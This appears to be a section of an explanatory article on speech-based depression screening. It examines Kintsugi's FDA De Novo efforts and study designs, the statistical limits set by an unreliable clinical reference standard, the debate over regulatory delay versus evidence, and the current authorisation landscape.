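A classifier's results can change even if its software doesn't, because a clinic may buy new microphones, move its appointments to video or start serving a different population. Staff can watch for this with little effort by tracking the share of people who are flagged, cleared or given an indeterminate result, separately by sex, age and device. A sudden rise in indeterminate results, for instance, probably means there is a problem with the audio.

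These counts leave out missed cases because nobody follows up the people who test negative. At 8.6% prevalence, about 3.5% of people who test negative on the *Annals* tool would have depression. A health system would have to interview about 270 randomly chosen people with negative results to have an 80% chance of noticing if that share doubled. A large insurer could afford this, but a single practice could not.

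How often to repeat validation is unsettled. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the FDA's committee, asked how often to revalidate software that changes weekly or even daily. None of the speakers who replied gave a figure, and Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said she thought it was impossible to evaluate something that changes all the time.

### Kintsugi's four years with the FDA

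Kintsugi made the best-documented attempt to get FDA authorisation for a speech test for depression. It used the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with nothing similar already on the market. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls for that type of device, such as clinical testing and a plan for managing performance after release.

Before applying, a company can ask the FDA for feedback in what is called a pre-submission. Chang lists the topics of Kintsugi's four, each of which led to a one-hour meeting:

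| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Use of the De Novo route; the reference standard |
| 2023 | Intended use; the reference standard again; pilot results; design of the main ("pivotal") study |
| 2024 | Lower bounds for sensitivity and specificity; the statistical plan; how to settle diagnoses in the pivotal study |
| 2025 | Clinical utility; design of the precision and human factors studies |

"Precision" here presumably means repeatability, its usual meaning in device testing. Human factors studies test whether people can use a device correctly. Kintsugi was therefore still discussing how to design two of the steps above in the year before it closed.

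The company registered three studies comparing its voice device with the SCID-5 in participants aged 22 or over. Syfrah (2022) and *Kintsugi Voice Device Study* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a site that republishes registry entries, describe the first. Syfrah (2024) and the same site's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study* describe the second, and Syfrah (2025) describes the third, which is the pivotal study.

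| | 2022–23 pilot | 2024 pilot | 2025 pivotal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 132 | Up to 500 | Up to 1,000 |
| Recruited from | California | United States | United States |
| Mix sought | Half with depression or anxiety | About half depressed | People reporting disruption to daily life |
| Speech analysed | The SCID interview itself | Answers to three prompts | Not specified |
| Conditions | Depression and anxiety | Depression | Depression |
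| Published results | None | None | None |

The design improved between the pilots. The 2022 pilot used audio from the interview itself, in which participants described their symptoms to a psychiatrist. Such speech is much easier to classify than ordinary talk. In the 2024 study, participants recorded their answers separately on the day of the interview.

None of the three studies recruited consecutive patients. The pilots sought an even split between cases and non-cases, and the pivotal study admitted only people who reported problems such as missed appointments or trouble concentrating. This rule probably raised the share of cases, which the study needed to do. At 8.6% prevalence, 1,000 people would include 86 cases, and if 35% of results were indeterminate, only about 56 of those cases would have a usable result. A true sensitivity of 80% would then give a lower confidence bound of about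 69.5%, just short of Kintsugi's 70% target.

Passing would have been weak evidence that a test was useful in an ordinary clinic, because a test with exactly 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity has a positive predictive value of only 18% at that prevalence.

The FDA probably saw results that the public hasn't, since the 2023 meeting covered "pilot results" and the 132-person study finished that July. The team wrote in the registry entry for the 2024 pilot that it did not currently intend to publish the data. The pivotal study enrolled its first participant in March 2025 and was due to finish by November. Its registry entry, last updated in April 2025, still lists it as recruiting, so it is unclear whether the study finished. Chang promised in the closing statement to release the company's "formative research". The SCID-5 results would be the most useful part, because they could show whether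 the classifier is as accurate against clinicians' diagnoses as it is against questionnaires.

### Did Kintsugi apply?

Accounts of the De Novo application conflict. Chang's slides refer to the pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests that an application existed. The company did not receive clearance, although Chang's closing statement that it "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance" could be read to mean that it did.

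Given the other evidence, it is most likely that Kintsugi never applied and that Chang's slides described an application still in preparation. The FDA's summary of the November 2025 meeting calls the submission "upcoming". Hart reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission, and that government shutdowns added to the delay. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, states in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) that Kintsugi never got to file. It gives no source, but its account fits the dates. Kintsugi had little time to apply between the November meeting and its closure by mid-February, and two supporting studies were apparently still being designed during 2025.

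### The kappa of 0.28

One of Chang's slides says that a model "perfect to the SCID-5 (k=0.28)" would have a lower bound of 75% for sensitivity and specificity. According to the transcript, she explained that even a perfect model would score only 75% because the SCID-5 is "a little bit shaky as ground truth".

Kappa measures how much two clinicians agree beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

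If two clinicians assess the same people and each diagnoses depression in half of them, they will agree on 50% by chance. A kappa of 0.28 then means that they agree on 64%. If their errors are independent and they are equally accurate with depressed and healthy people, each must be right about 76% of the time, because 0.765² + 0.235² = 0.64. A perfect model would therefore appear about 76% accurate when compared with one such clinician. Chang's 75% probably comes from this calculation or a similar one.

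The logic is sound, but the kappa appears to come from a different kind of interview. It matches the result for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, where pairs of clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way. Clinicians using versions of the SCID have usually agreed better, with kappas above 0.6. At 0.6, the same calculation gives a maximum of 89% for a perfect model.

Researchers can also raise the ceiling by using more than one clinician. If each were right 76.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 86% of the time. Another remedy is to count only diagnoses made with high confidence, as Kintsugi's pivotal study did in its main analysis. Researchers should improve an unreliable reference standard rather than assume that a low-scoring model is better than it looks, because a poor model would get a low score too.

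### Delay and proof

Chang complained mainly about delays. She told the committee that rounds of FDA feedback took a hundred days or more and that Kintsugi had needed seven years to get from prototype to live use, while depression and suicide deaths kept rising. Innolitics adds that regulators should count the harm of not having a device as well as the harm the device might do. It says Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work, more than half of the $30 million that Chang says went into the company.

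Innolitics proposes gathering less evidence before release and collecting it continuously afterwards. Its best argument is that a study before release can't detect whether a model later gets worse as patients and clinics change. It also says companies are stuck, because insurers want evidence from ordinary care before they pay, and companies can't gather that evidence until the FDA lets them sell.

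Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued the opposite at the meeting. He said the FDA too often authorises products on the promise of later studies, and called this "a bad recipe". He wanted companies to test for changes in performance before release, alongside randomised studies. He also warned that people harmed by a faulty device find it harder to sue once the FDA has authorised it. Innolitics concedes that a company's incentive to pay for further evidence drops to nearly zero after authorisation.

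How much the delay harmed patients depends on how many the tool would have helped, which nobody has measured. If the flags lead to treatment, seven years is a serious loss. If busy clinics ignore them, or if the extra interviews displace patients with more obvious needs, the delay did patients no harm. Faster review might not have saved the company. Innolitics lists several digital health companies that failed after winning authorisation, including Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised products when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

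Abrams and Zuckerman were speaking mostly about therapy chatbots, which can harm a user directly. A screening aid that leads only to a questionnaire is less dangerous, so it seems reasonable to let clinics use one before anyone has completed a trial of patient outcomes. Studies of its repeatability and its accuracy against clinicians' interviews should still come first, because they cost less than an outcome trial and a clinic can't tell patients what a result means without them. Regulators could then make authorisation lapse unless the outcome trial follows. That trial could introduce the software at randomly chosen clinics first and use the others as the comparison.

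### What regulators have authorised

No speech test for depression or anxiety appears to have FDA authorisation as of late 2026. At a November 2025 meeting, FDA staff's only examples of authorised digital mental health diagnostics were computerised attention tests used in assessing ADHD and two aids for diagnosing autism in children. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. That doesn't rule out an authorised speech classifier, since most aren't generative. Moen, who writes for a company with its own app, also found that the FDA had published no guidance on the subject since the meeting.

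Regulatory status is harder to check in Europe because public device registers have long been incomplete. EU rules generally require an independent body to assess software that informs a diagnosis, and no speech test for depression or anxiety is publicly known to have passed one of these assessments. British rules have let the makers of many such programs certify their own products, so a UK registration alone would be weak evidence of accuracy.

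As Innolitics points out, a company can market such a tool without authorisation by calling it a wellness product or adding a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis. Sonde Health, for example, offers an app that analyses 30-second voice journals. Speech Technology's *Study Confirms Voice's Ability to Detect Mental Health Issues* reports that the app's risk ratings were significantly related to results on the M3 Checklist, a questionnaire. Like most evidence in the field, this compares a tool with a questionnaire, a step that comes before any comparison with a clinician's interview.

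There appears to be no published randomised trial of a speech test for depression or anxiety in routine care. A health system could now run one without paying for a licence, because the Kintsugi model is free. Turning the model into an authorised product would be harder. Nicholas Cummins, who studies speech analysis at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. He thinks companies are more likely to use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation.
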